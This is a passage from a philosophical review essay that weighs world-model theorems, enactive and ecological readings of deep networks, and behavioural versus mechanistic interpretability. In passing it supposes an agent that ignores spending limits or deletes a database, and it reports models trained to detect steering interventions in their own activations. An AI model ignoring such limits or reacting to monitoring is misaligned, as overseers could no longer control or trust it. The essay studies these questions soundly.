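Pressing a button is one sub-goal and each push of the door adds two (the push and its result), so ten pushes give a depth of 21. With a regret of 0.5, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.20 at that depth and at most 0.02 at a depth of 2,001. So an agent that does half as well as the best possible agent on very long goals must have learned accurate probabilities, even if it often fails. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If one push in a thousand jammed the door for a few minutes, the bound at a depth of 21 would be about 0.01 even for a perfect agent, which is ten times the probability of a jam. An agent can do well on short goals without having learned about events like that.

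The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. A robot that has to open a door on its next step needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It would push if pushing works 70% of the time and pulling 60%, and it would also push if the figures were 20% and 10%. If both actions work equally often, either choice is optimal whatever the figure is. Richens and colleagues prove that for this reason nobody can recover even a rough range for any transition probability from a perfect short-sighted agent.

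An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 steps of random exploration, the estimates had an average error of 0.066 when the procedure used goals of up to depth 10, and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, the error stayed above 0.15 at every goal depth. The procedure worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption about regret. But these agents planned with an explicit, built-in model. The test therefore shows that a researcher can recover such a model from behaviour, while the claim about agents without a built-in model still rests on the proof.

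### What the theorem leaves open

The recovery procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it doesn't show where or how the model is stored. A printed list of answers could replace the robot, with "red" for every k from 0 to 6 and "blue" from 7 to 10. A researcher could recover 0.7 from the list just as well, even though the number doesn't appear on it. Richens and colleagues say their result establishes that an agent's policy, the rule that connects situations and goals to actions, encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. In Harding's terms, they have shown information but not use. Hutto and Myin could accept the whole proof, since they deny that carrying information is enough for content.

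The information might not be inside the agent. Suppose a sign on the door says that the door opens seven times in ten, and the robot has learned to read signs. Its choices would still reveal the probability, but the figure would be on the sign. The theorem allows this because the sign is part of the state that the robot can see.

Most environments have no such sign, though, which is a problem for Brooks. A robot that can see everything can look for the door, as he recommended, instead of remembering where it is, but looking doesn't usually reveal how often the door would open if the robot pushed it. Brooks was mostly arguing against stored descriptions of the present, whereas the theorem is about how the world changes. The theorem also applies only to agents competent at many goals over many steps. Herbert and Beer's circle-catching agent each did one thing, so neither is a counterexample.

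Full observation is a strong assumption, since no real robot sees everything. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about the parts of its environment it can't see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses partial observation.

The theorem mainly gives researchers a reason to look for a world model inside a neural network. A network's activations determine its choices, so if the choices encode a model, the activations must carry that information too, at least while the network is processing the relevant inputs. Researchers still have to find out which activations carry it, and whether later layers use it in a form recognisable as a model.

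### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that every good regulator, including agents like Beer's, has a model, but the model depends partly on the observer. Their agent and environment are coupled, as in Beer's equations, but change in discrete steps without randomness. The observer chooses a "good set" of joint states, such as all those in which a room is at a comfortable temperature. The agent is a good regulator if some group of joint states lies within the good set and the system never leaves that group once in it.

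Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees, switches it on at 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the heater is on at 19 degrees, the system goes through four joint states (on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20) and then starts again. It never leaves these states, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

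An observer can now interpret the thermostat as having beliefs. In this group the heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20, so the observer says the thermostat believes the temperature is 19 or 20 when its heater is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs change much as a person's would. Someone who knew the room was at 19 or 20 and heated it for one step would expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then read 21, they would conclude that it was 21. But the thermostat switches off at that reading, so its belief becomes "20 or 21", which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow agents to forget in this way, and prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute suitable beliefs to it.

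Virgo and colleagues admit that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so any belief an observer attributes to it never changes, while a detective's beliefs change with every clue. They place many of the simple agents cited as evidence against inner models somewhere between these two. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, so the theorem can't show whether a particular agent's model is worth mentioning.

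The two theorems differ in what the observer knows beforehand. In the thermostat example, the observer already knows that heating adds one degree and uses this to decide which beliefs make sense, whereas in the door example, the researcher learns the probability from the robot. Richens and colleagues can therefore claim that the agent has learned something about its environment, which Virgo and colleagues don't claim about the thermostat.

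Enactivists may find the observer's version easier to accept. The good set can consist of states of the agent itself, such as safe body temperatures, so an organism that regulates itself well also has a model of its environment in this sense. Virgo and colleagues suggest a connection with sense-making, because the attributed beliefs are derived from the system's dynamics, not used to explain them. But the observer chooses the goal, whereas on the autopoietic view a living thing's goals come from the way it maintains itself. Virgo and colleagues mention that the good set could be all the states in which the system still exists.

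### Maps and plans in trained agents

Neither theorem shows what training produces inside a network. Wijmans and colleagues, in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), trained simulated agents to reach a point at a given distance and direction. The agents were blind and sensed only their own movement, so they could detect a wall only when they failed to move. They learned by reinforcement, and nothing in their recurrent networks was designed for making maps.

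The agents reached the goal about 95% of the time in new environments. They followed walls, took shortcuts and used about the last 1,000 steps of their experience. The researchers found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memories, along with neurons that detected collisions. The maps were selective and depended on the task, so they were closer to the partial models that Brooks allowed than to a complete floor plan.

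Because the buildings were new, training could not have stored their layouts in the weights. Each agent had to build its record as it moved, and since it couldn't see, it couldn't keep checking its surroundings as Herbert did. This is good evidence that a general-purpose network will learn to make a map when it has no easier way to find out where things are, but it doesn't show that an agent with a camera would make one.

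Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether an agent uses its internal states to plan, a question Richens and colleagues leave open. They studied an agent called DRC that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the results of its moves.

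Bush and colleagues first used probes to find, in the agent's activations, concepts that a planner would need. They then watched plans form in those activations, and when they changed the plans, the agent's behaviour changed. The agent had learned a method that closely resembled a search working forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal, pursuing several possibilities at once. They describe these results as the first evidence from inside a network that a model-free agent can learn to plan.

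The agent also began to benefit from extra computation at about the same point in training as the plans appeared. This benefit is hard to explain by coupling alone. A Sokoban puzzle doesn't change until the player moves, so an agent that computes for longer before moving gets no new information from it. Any improvement must come from how the network processes the information it already has. A dynamicist could still describe this processing as a trajectory settling towards a solution, but it would be a trajectory of the network alone. The result comes from one agent in one game, and Sokoban rewards planning more than most tasks do.

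### Trails as memory

An agent that can see may store some of its memory in its environment. Evolved agents can store a bit of information by where they move, and *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents trained by reinforcement learning. The paper defines an artifact as something the agent can observe that carries information about the past, such as a trail of breadcrumbs. It proves that artifacts reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history.

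Suppose an agent is searching eight rooms and may already have searched any combination of them. There are 256 combinations, so the agent needs 8 bits to remember which rooms it has searched. If it drops a crumb in each doorway as it leaves, it can check for a crumb when it reaches a room instead of remembering those 8 bits.

To measure this kind of memory, the researchers compare how much capacity agents need to reach the same performance when they can and can't see the path they have taken. For example, if an agent that sees its path does as well with 20 units as another does with 50, the path substitutes for the other 30. The trained agents did use their paths as memory. Leaving a visible path was enough for this to happen, and the agents didn't have to be designed to use it or rewarded for leaving a useful trail.

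A trail records the past and doesn't replace the kind of model that Richens and colleagues recover. A crumb in a doorway shows that the agent has been there, but not how often the door sticks. The trail still affects what a researcher should expect to find in the network. A trained agent should perform worse when the trail is hidden, even though its weights stay the same.

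## Enactive and ecological readings of deep networks

The machines that Brooks and Beer studied had real or simulated bodies. Most deep networks have no body and only classify images or produce text, so it isn't obvious how someone who distrusts talk of inner representation should interpret them. Several philosophers and psychologists have made proposals, which differ considerably in how much they would change a researcher's work.

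### Weights as habits

Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher in the phenomenological tradition, which describes experience from the first-person point of view, argued that acquiring a skill changes how the world appears to someone and does not just give them more stored facts to consult. His example was a blind man learning to use a cane. At first, the man may have to work out where the tip is from the pressure on his hand, and then the shape of whatever it touches. Once he is used to the cane, he simply feels the kerb. In Merleau-Ponty's account, past experiences settle into habits like sediment in a liquid.

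Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, apply this idea to deep learning. Training pictures affect a network only by changing its weights, which it then uses on every new picture. The network does not store the pictures individually. The paper therefore compares training to forming a habit, and treats a pattern of activation as a stage in exercising that habit rather than as an inner symbol.

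Computational phenomenology is a method of describing a cognitive process as a person experiences it and comparing that description with how a trained network does a similar task. For example, in an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer, a subject looked at a room through a mirror that tilted it by 45 degrees, and after a few minutes the room suddenly looked upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that objects in the room, and especially faces, served as anchors for this shift. RotNet, a network trained to tell how far a picture has been rotated, also seems to rely on objects and faces, because its activations are strongest over those parts of the picture.

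A second comparison concerns imagination. Jean-Paul Sartre denied that a mental image is a stored copy, and pointed out that you can picture the Panthéon without being able to count its columns. An engineer can use an image classifier to produce pictures by adjusting random noise until the output for some label is very active. Things in these pictures are often similarly hard to count, and the pictures may combine several viewpoints. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that imagining something red reuses part of the process for seeing red, so it doesn't require retrieving a symbol for the colour.

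Some enactive critics reject the view that a network learns symbols like Fodor's. They object that activations can be useful to engineers without being symbols for the network. This is a fair objection to a common inference, but one can believe in latent representations without believing in symbols of this kind. The "mine" direction in Othello-GPT takes continuous values, came from gradual changes to the weights, and is only one part of a larger pattern. It could be part of a habit and still carry information that later layers use.

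Beckmann and his co-authors come close to accepting this. They allow that particular regions of a network may have particular roles, and they say that neurons that respond to a single concept are compatible with their view, since those neurons may also have other functions. They mainly oppose the hope of breaking the whole computation down into operations on such units.

The weakest step in Beckmann and colleagues' argument is probably their comparison of a network's opacity with our own. They find it unsurprising that researchers can't easily describe how a network recognises a face, since people can't describe how they do it themselves. But people can't describe it because introspection gives them no access to the intermediate steps, whereas researchers can record every activation in a network and only have trouble making sense of them. Their difficulty in describing the computation isn't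 evidence that it has no describable parts.

The method also relies on standard interpretation techniques. The evidence about RotNet came from a map of its activations, and Beckmann and colleagues compare removing part of a network with Merleau-Ponty's studies of patients with brain injuries. Phenomenology adds a source of hypotheses. For example, a researcher who hypothesizes from phenomenology that faces are anchors can cover the faces in the test pictures and check whether RotNet becomes less accurate.

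Beckmann and his co-authors distinguish their approach from enactivism, which studies an organism and its environment from the outside. They begin with experience, in which they find no separation between the two, and consider this more faithful to phenomenology. But this starting point makes the comparison between people and networks lopsided, because only the human side includes first-person description. They also admit that language poses a special difficulty, since people learn it by living with others and a network has nothing equivalent. They describe the programme as an outline and accept that an engineer might prefer a representational framework for some questions. Beckmann's later work with Matthieu Queloz, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), draws on mechanistic interpretability, so an interest in phenomenology is evidently compatible with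 studying a network's internals.

Pichat (2024) makes a proposal closer to Varela's own ideas in *Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. He describes a weight as the amount of attention that a neuron gives to one of its inputs. By adding up the weighted inputs, the neuron combines the previous layer's categories into a new one, which training keeps if it helps with the task. Pichat argues that the network constructs these categories rather than discovering properties already in the world, because the categories depend on the data, the architecture and the mathematical operations that its designers chose. He still thinks researchers should analyse weights and activations, but without expecting the categories to match human ones.

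The conclusion about construction doesn't follow. A thermal camera and an ordinary camera pick out different features of a house because engineers built them differently, but the house has both the heat and the colours. If vision models and language models arrange concepts in similar ways, as the work on Jacobian lenses suggested, that also counts against the idea that categories depend mainly on a network's design. Comparing weights to attention is also difficult, because weights can be negative and it is hard to see what a negative amount of attention would be.

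### Time to contact

Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, blame the opacity of deep networks on representational theory. A network has millions of weights, and the images it processes vary in colour, shape, lighting and much else. A researcher who takes a representational view has to work out which of these features the network represents and which units compute what, and the theory does little to narrow down the answers. Faries and Raja think ecological psychology can do so, because it specifies in advance which pattern in the input matters for a given task.

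Their main example is tau, which an observer can use to judge how soon an approaching object will arrive. Tau is the size of the object's image divided by the rate at which the image is growing. If an object of width W is at distance D and approaches at a constant speed v, its image spans an angle of about W/D radians, which grows at a rate of Wv/D². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives D/v, the time until contact.

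| Approaching object | Width | Distance | Speed | Image size | Growth per second | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.2 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 s |
| Car | 2 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | 0.05 | 0.025 | 2 s |

The car's image is larger and grows faster, but both objects will arrive in two seconds. An observer who detects tau can therefore time a response without knowing an object's width, distance, speed, colour or shape.

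To model how a brain judges time to contact, a researcher who follows Faries and Raja would start with the data and train a network on scenes that contain tau. Faries and Raja reason that the brain performs this task by detecting tau, so a network that models the brain must detect it too, and the researcher can ignore every other way the scenes vary.

This last step is the weakest, because a network can learn a shortcut even when tau is available. Suppose every training video shows a ball 0.2 metres wide approaching at 5 metres per second. An image size of 0.02 then always means two seconds to contact and 0.04 always means one second, so the network could give perfect answers from a single frame. The researcher can test for this shortcut by showing the network a ball twice as wide, 10 metres away and approaching at the same speed. Its image size is 0.04 and is growing by 0.02 per second.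 A network that uses tau will answer two seconds, one that uses image size will answer one second, and one that uses only the growth rate will answer about 1.4 seconds.

The ecological theory is useful here because it supplies a precise hypothesis and suggests which rival hypotheses to test, but it can't establish the result in advance. It may even be wrong about which variable people use. The optical rule for outfielders, which also came from this tradition, did worse than a predictive model when Aguado and López-Moliner varied gravity.

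Faries and Raja also predict that a network which models a brain as an object approaches will be tau-coupled to its input, whatever measure of the network's overall activity the researcher chooses. Two quantities are tau-coupled if their taus stay in a constant ratio, and a researcher can calculate a tau for any changing quantity, including total activation. Faries and Raja cite studies in which brain activity, recorded by electrodes on the scalp, appeared to be coupled to the tau of an approaching object.

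That test is too easy to pass. Suppose a white ball approaches against a black background, and a network's total activation is proportional to the number of white pixels. That number grows with the square of the image size, so the tau of the activation is half the tau of the image. The two are perfectly coupled, but the network might only be adding up brightness. An untrained network could do the same, which is the problem Heap and colleagues found with features in random networks. A better test would vary image size and growth rate while holding tau fixed, look for activations that stay the same, and then edit those activations to see whether the network's answer changes.

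If the edit works, a representationalist will say that the network represents time to contact. An ecological psychologist can reply that tau is present in the light, so the network detects it and doesn't need to represent it. The two could agree about every measurement and about what to try next.

Faries and Raja admit that their approach doesn't explain how a network detects ecological information. They take encouragement from a mathematical proof by Tsao and Tsao that two patterns in the changing light are enough to separate objects and track them, but the proof doesn't show that trained networks do it this way. Faries and Raja also limit their proposal to networks that serve as models of cognition, so applying it to a spam filter, for example, would require a further argument.

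### Language without stakes

People who discuss death on social media sometimes write "unalive" instead of "dead", because automated filters may hide posts that contain certain words. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) use this practice, known as algospeak, to show what they think language models lack. The users have something they want to say, they risk losing the conversation if they can't say it, and their community understands the new word because its members have dealt with the same filters.

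Birhane and McGann argue that strong claims about language models rest on two assumptions: that a language is a complete thing that a model can capture, and that data can contain everything essential about it. Enactivists regard language as an activity, which they often call "languaging". A transcript leaves out most of the gestures and pauses, and it can't include the next turn, which may change what the previous one meant. One study that Birhane and McGann cite found that people in conversation ask for clarification about once every 84 seconds on average, so participants are continually repairing the exchange together.

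On this account, human language depends on embodiment, participation and precarity. Speakers have bodies that give them needs and a shared world to point at. They help build the conversation and the language itself. They also have something to lose, such as a friendship or a job. Birhane and McGann argue that a language model has none of the three, and that comparing its sentences with human ones can't show otherwise. They liken its output to the new landscape a video game generates wherever the player walks, which doesn't depict any real place.

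Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite an April 2023 exchange in which ChatGPT lost track of the conversation, and a test in which more than 90% of 1,008 ChatGPT jokes were repeats of the same 25. They also say that models rarely ask for clarification. The argument about precarity doesn't depend on this evidence, because a newer model might do better in all three respects without having anything at stake.

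Birhane and McGann's argument is weakest where it moves from agency to reliability. They claim that text generation has no reliable relationship to the real world because the model shares no experience with its users. But a thermometer gives reliable readings without sharing experience with anyone, so whether a model's text tracks the world is a separate empirical question. They also say that a language model's output is not the same phenomenon as human language, just as an airliner is not a guide to how hummingbirds fly. That may be right, but explaining how a model produces text would still require studying its internals, as explaining how an airliner stays up requires studying its wings.

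Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar verdict by applying three conditions for autonomous agency. A system must be the product of its own activity (individuality), generate its own goals or standards (normativity), and be the source of its interaction with the environment (interactional asymmetry). They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

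They don't think this makes language models trivial. They warn that dismissing a model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together without understanding, may lead people to overlook its real effects. They prefer to call it "a library-that-talks", an automaton that can take part in a purposeful conversation although it has no purposes of its own. They also think that working with a model can change human agency. Unlike a pen, a model can help form a writer's intention, as when the writer accepts a suggested sentence before deciding what to say.

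Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, shares that interest in the human partner but describes the model differently. He considers language models "linguistic enactors", which take part in human sense-making by responding in dialogue, without a body or sensorimotor coupling. He wants researchers to assess how a system changes people's purposes and practices, as well as how it performs on its own. The term "enactor" is hard to reconcile with the autopoietic tradition, in which sense-making requires a system for which things can go well or badly. Responding in dialogue doesn't make a model such a system. Noller can avoid this problem by attributing the sense-making to the person and the model together, but then the label describes their relationship and gives little information about the network.

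### When the model acts, remembers and learns

These verdicts are easiest to accept for a transformer with fixed weights that answers one question. Each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next, so its output briefly affects its later processing, but its weights do not change. Its designers chose the training objectives, and it does nothing until someone sends a prompt. Many systems now do more, and each addition is relevant to different conditions.

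Suppose someone asks a language model that can run commands on a computer to repair a faulty program. The model runs a test, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the test again. Each edit affects the next error message, which in turn affects the next edit. In Beer's terms, the model's accumulated text is the agent's state, and the files are part of the environment's state. Because each affects how the other changes, the agent is coupled to its environment, although in discrete steps.

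As with the two one-neuron agents, a recording could not replace the environment. If a researcher altered one of the model's edits, the real computer would return a different error message, but a recording of its earlier output would still give the original one. A model that only summarises a fixed report is no more coupled to it than the sentiment networks were to their reviews.

This coupling still differs from that of the circle-catching agent. The neurons in Beer's agent continued to change while the object fell, but a language model does nothing while it waits for a command to finish. If a colleague changes the file in the meantime, the change won't affect the model until it next reads the file. An enactivist might also doubt that opening files amounts to having a body. Rafiee and Sutton explicitly leave open whether embodiment in AI requires a robot or could include software with tools.

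Giving a model tools helps most with interactional asymmetry, because the model then starts many of the exchanges, though usually within a task that a person has set. Tools don't give the model norms of its own, since it may adopt the sub-goal of passing a test, but it does so because someone asked for a working program. Autopoietic enactivists have never considered coupling alone sufficient for cognition.

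Stored memory is relevant to a model's individuality. A model that writes notes and reads them a week later is affected by its own past activity, even though its weights haven't changed. An agent is affected in much the same way by a trail it left in its environment. But deleting the notes would only make the model less useful, and it would still run.

Continued learning changes a system more deeply, because the system's activity alters the weights that help determine what it does next. The system is then partly a product of its own activity, and it may even have something to maintain. Networks that keep learning can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old skills, and from loss of plasticity, in which they gradually lose the ability to learn. An enactivist who allows precariousness outside biology, as Birhane and McGann do for skills and social relations,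 could ask whether a network preserves its competence against these threats. It would do so only if it regulated its own activity to that end, for example by practising a fading skill without an engineer scheduling the practice.

Normativity is the hardest condition to meet. If an agent had to pay for its own computing and stopped when its account was empty, failure would have consequences for it. But an engineer could top up the account a year later and restart the agent unchanged, whereas a dead bacterium can't be restarted because its parts have decayed. This difference matters if norms require a system that produces its own parts, as enactivists who base norms on life will say, but not if they require only a system that can stop operating.

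Agents like these may also need different tests. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues from an enactivist position that evaluators of systems with tools and memory should study how behaviour unfolds over time, how it responds to disturbance, and how early actions affect later ones. One of her reasons is that small changes in wording can change an answer. In 2022, for instance, Google's LaMDA gave divergent answers to near-equivalent questions about the importance of family. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to what such a system will do, but researchers can still study the states that produce the answers.

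### A programme for design

In May 2026, Rafiee and Sutton published advice about what to build, proposing that AI take more account of experience, autonomy, embodiment and the inseparability of action and perception. One of their examples, taken from a reply by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, is a model that has learned from data that a traffic light turns from green to yellow to red. The model can predict the sequence, but it has no other way to decide what to do if the light breaks. They argue that an enactive system could explore and find out what to do.

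Rafiee and Sutton grade existing methods by who decides what counts as success. In supervised learning, people label the right answers, and the system has no way of its own to detect its errors. A control system, such as a thermostat, measures how far it is from a target at each moment. A reinforcement learner can also evaluate a whole course of action by its eventual results. Some learners also generate their own reward when their predictions improve, which makes the standard less dependent on any one task. But designers still choose the target or the reward, and Rafiee and Sutton conclude that nobody has yet built a system whose standards come from its own organisation.

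The programme is weakest as a guide to engineering. Its proponents acknowledge that they haven't made its concepts measurable. They don't know what would count as a higher degree of inseparability between action and perception, or whether self-maintenance in a machine should refer to its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. Until these questions are settled, two engineers could build very different systems and both claim to be following the programme.

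A researcher could still find a world model inside a system built on enactive principles. Someone who knows how to change the sequence of a traffic light knows what would happen if they pressed the crossing button, and Richens and colleagues define that kind of knowledge as a world model. Rafiee and Sutton themselves list world models among the frameworks that capture part of the link between action and perception.

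They don't claim that enactive systems would be easier to interpret. In some ways such systems might be, because an engineer who knows an agent's body and reward can better guess what it needs to track. General value functions, another framework on their list, consist of learned predictions about signals the designer specifies, so a researcher would know from the start what each prediction was about. But continual learning would make post-hoc analysis harder. If the weights change every day, a probe that worked on Monday may fail on Friday, and the researcher would have to find out whether the agent had lost the information or had started to encode it differently.

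## Whether studying interaction can replace studying internals

If a network's internals are hard to read and its weights keep changing, a researcher might do better to study what the system does. People who recommend this may mean any of three things. The replacement claim is that studying interaction can answer the questions people now ask about internals, so nobody needs to look inside. The supplement claim is that each kind of study finds things the other misses. The direction claim is that researchers should study interaction before they look inside, because it determines which system to analyse and under what conditions.

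Beer's work on the circle-catching agent fits the direction claim. He studied how the agent swept back and forth beneath a falling object, then analysed its network to explain that movement. An enactivist therefore doesn't have to accept the replacement claim. Some recent arguments for putting behaviour first draw on neuroscience and complex systems research instead of enactivism.

### Belief and acceptance

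In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) criticise a common way of testing whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. To test for beliefs, for example, a researcher lists the features of a belief, finds a candidate state inside the network, and checks whether the state has those features. The state might have to be usually accurate, fit with related states, work the same way across topics, and guide the model's output.

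Their main objection is that a state could pass these checks without being a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true when deciding what to do. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient is probably not allergic to penicillin but can't find the records, so she treats him as allergic when she chooses a drug. If a colleague asks what she believes, she says he probably isn't allergic. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances also depend on what is at stake.

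To tell whether a model believes a statement or merely accepts it, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this. Resolving the dispute over whether language models have a truth direction wouldn't help, because statements a model merely accepts might lie along the same direction as those it believes.

Varying the stakes is a good experiment, but behaviour alone may not be enough to interpret the result. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that a database is a spare copy. Deleting a spare copy gains 1 point, and deleting the original loses 5. The expected result of deleting is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the agent should delete. If deleting the original loses 100 points, the expected result is −9.1, and the agent should leave the database alone. Its action changes with the stakes although its belief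 doesn't. A researcher could ask the agent how confident it is, but Friedman and Duede themselves note that models' reports about how they work are often misleading. A well-tested probe of the agent's internals, run at each level of stakes, might help. If the reading stayed steady, that would suggest a belief, whereas a reading that shifted with the stakes would suggest an acceptance.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. The philosopher Williams examined evidence from a model writing a rhyming couplet. After the model had settled on "hat" as the last word, the alternative "cat" still influenced how it wrote the line. Williams took this as a sign that the model wasn't committed to "hat" as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a backup available. The internal evidence fits both interpretations.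 A researcher could look for a difference by making "hat" unusable halfway through the line and checking whether the model switches smoothly to "cat".

### Behaviour first

Friedman and Duede call their alternative "ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis". They treat a language model as a participant in a conversation, and the conversation as its environment. A researcher can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can still access. The researcher then records the model's behaviour, including what it writes and which tools it uses.

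The tests should be severe, meaning that a system without the property being tested would almost certainly fail. Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent respects spending limits. An agent that ignores limits might still stay under them in 90% of ordinary tasks, so passing one of those tasks is weak evidence. A pass is strong evidence if the task creates such an incentive to overspend that an agent that ignores limits would stay under them only 2% of the time.

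One of their examples is a study by Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, the researchers asked again. Both the models' stated views and their choices had shifted. Anyone deploying a model for long conversations would want to know this, whether or not the model has beliefs.

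In another example, Sui, Duede and colleagues found that invented output tends to read more like a story than accurate output does. Friedman and Duede suggest checking unusually story-like answers more carefully. That seems reasonable, though true answers can also be story-like, such as an account of a shipwreck.

Friedman and Duede sometimes seem to accept the replacement claim. For example, they propose to answer many pressing questions by observing what models do, while mostly setting aside whether the models have mental states. But they also say that work on mechanisms should continue, as long as nobody treats it as the largest part of the explanation. They follow the example of a 2017 neuroscience paper by John Krakauer and colleagues, which fits the direction claim better.

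One of Krakauer's cases concerns weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals across the whole body. When they observed the fish catching prey, they realised that such signals were mostly for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. They learned which signal to use by observing behaviour, but they still had to study the mechanism.

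Friedman and Duede don't call themselves enactivists. By "ecological" they mean sensitive to the conditions in which a system operates, and they don't rely on Gibson's theory of perception. An enactivist may welcome their programme, but its success wouldn't be evidence that cognition requires having a body or having to keep oneself alive.

They accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they consider slow, cautious progress a strength. But this is a problem for a developer who needs to know what a model will do in untested conditions. Knowing what causes the behaviour might help.

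### Experiments on the inside

*Interaction, not Dissection* seems closest to claiming that studying interaction can replace studying internals, but it proposes replacing only the usual aim of interpretability and keeping the tools. It argues that researchers should stop trying to map a language model's internal states and assign contents to them, and should instead treat interpretability methods as ways of interacting with the model, by manipulating it and studying how it responds.

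When researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On the mapping view, they had found the model's representation of a spider. A radical enactivist could accept the interaction view's description, that the swap changes the answer, without accepting that they had found a representation.

Describing an intervention's effects is safer than saying what a direction represents, but a description of only one intervention misses the wider pattern. The swap from "France" to "China" changed answers about capitals, languages and continents. "This direction stands for the country" is a short way to predict those results and the results of tests nobody has run. Someone who holds the interaction view can keep that generalisation as a summary of how the model responds, but the summary then serves much of the purpose that representationalists had for an internal map. Monitoring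 is harder to describe in terms of interaction, because a researcher who only reads activations during ordinary use isn't manipulating anything.

The interaction view is right that an intervention is not always a neutral measurement. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect vectors added to their activations. On concepts absent from its training, the best model detected 95.5% of the additions and named the concept in 71.2% of cases, with no false alarms. A model might therefore respond to the intervention itself as well as to the concept. However, these models were specially trained to detect the additions, and despite detecting them, they were easier to steer than the original models.

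### The complex-systems argument

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to explaining a network from its smallest parts upwards. They think researchers should begin with higher-level patterns, because large networks are complex systems with vast numbers of weakly interacting components. Weather is also a complex system, and meteorologists predict it without tracking every molecule.

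They also argue that an advanced model is too complex to summarize fully. Its weights take up terabytes, and a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, engineers could have built a much smaller model. A short explanation must therefore omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a strong argument against hoping for a complete and simple account of a large model, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour. It also applies to behavioural studies, since a paragraph about how a model usually acts will omit unusual cases.

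Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. Google DeepMind spent months finding the components its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model used for one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that returns have been "roughly nonexistent". That judgment was harsh in May 2025. It is harder to defend now that researchers have changed models' unstated intermediate steps and predicted the new answers, though doubts about scale remain.

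The essay recommends representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, so it still calls for studying internals, even though it sounds like a case for replacement. Its position is closest to the direction claim, since higher-level characteristics determine what to look for inside the network. It treats representations as the main units of analysis, so its argument is not enactive.

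### The same behaviour from different causes

The view that studying interaction can replace studying internals has been more common in practice than in philosophy. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft concluded that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence after testing it on mathematics, coding, law and other subjects without examining its internals. In *Real sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) finds the tests valuable but rejects the inference. A language model's score on a psychological test is weaker evidence than the same score from a child, because we already know that the child's brain resembles an adult's and have no such background knowledge about the model.

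He also argues that how a system produces an answer matters. Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse, seemed to do arithmetic, tapping his hoof fourteen times for seven times two, but he was responding to small, unintended movements by the people around him. Investigators discovered this through behavioural experiments, such as testing whether Hans could still answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. So the story supports careful study of interaction at least as much as looking inside.

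Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length, of which there are finitely many, and retrieves a suitable reply at each turn. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but nearly everyone agrees that it would not be intelligent. Two machines could therefore behave identically even if one reasons and the other only retrieves stored replies.

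The example shows that behaviour doesn't logically determine its cause, but it doesn't make retrieval a likely explanation of any real system. If each turn could be any of 10,000 sentences, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible ten-turn conversations, far too many for a physical machine to store. A researcher who knows a network's size can therefore use its behaviour to rule out a complete table. It is much harder to rule out thousands of narrow rules, or a mixture of rules and stored answers.

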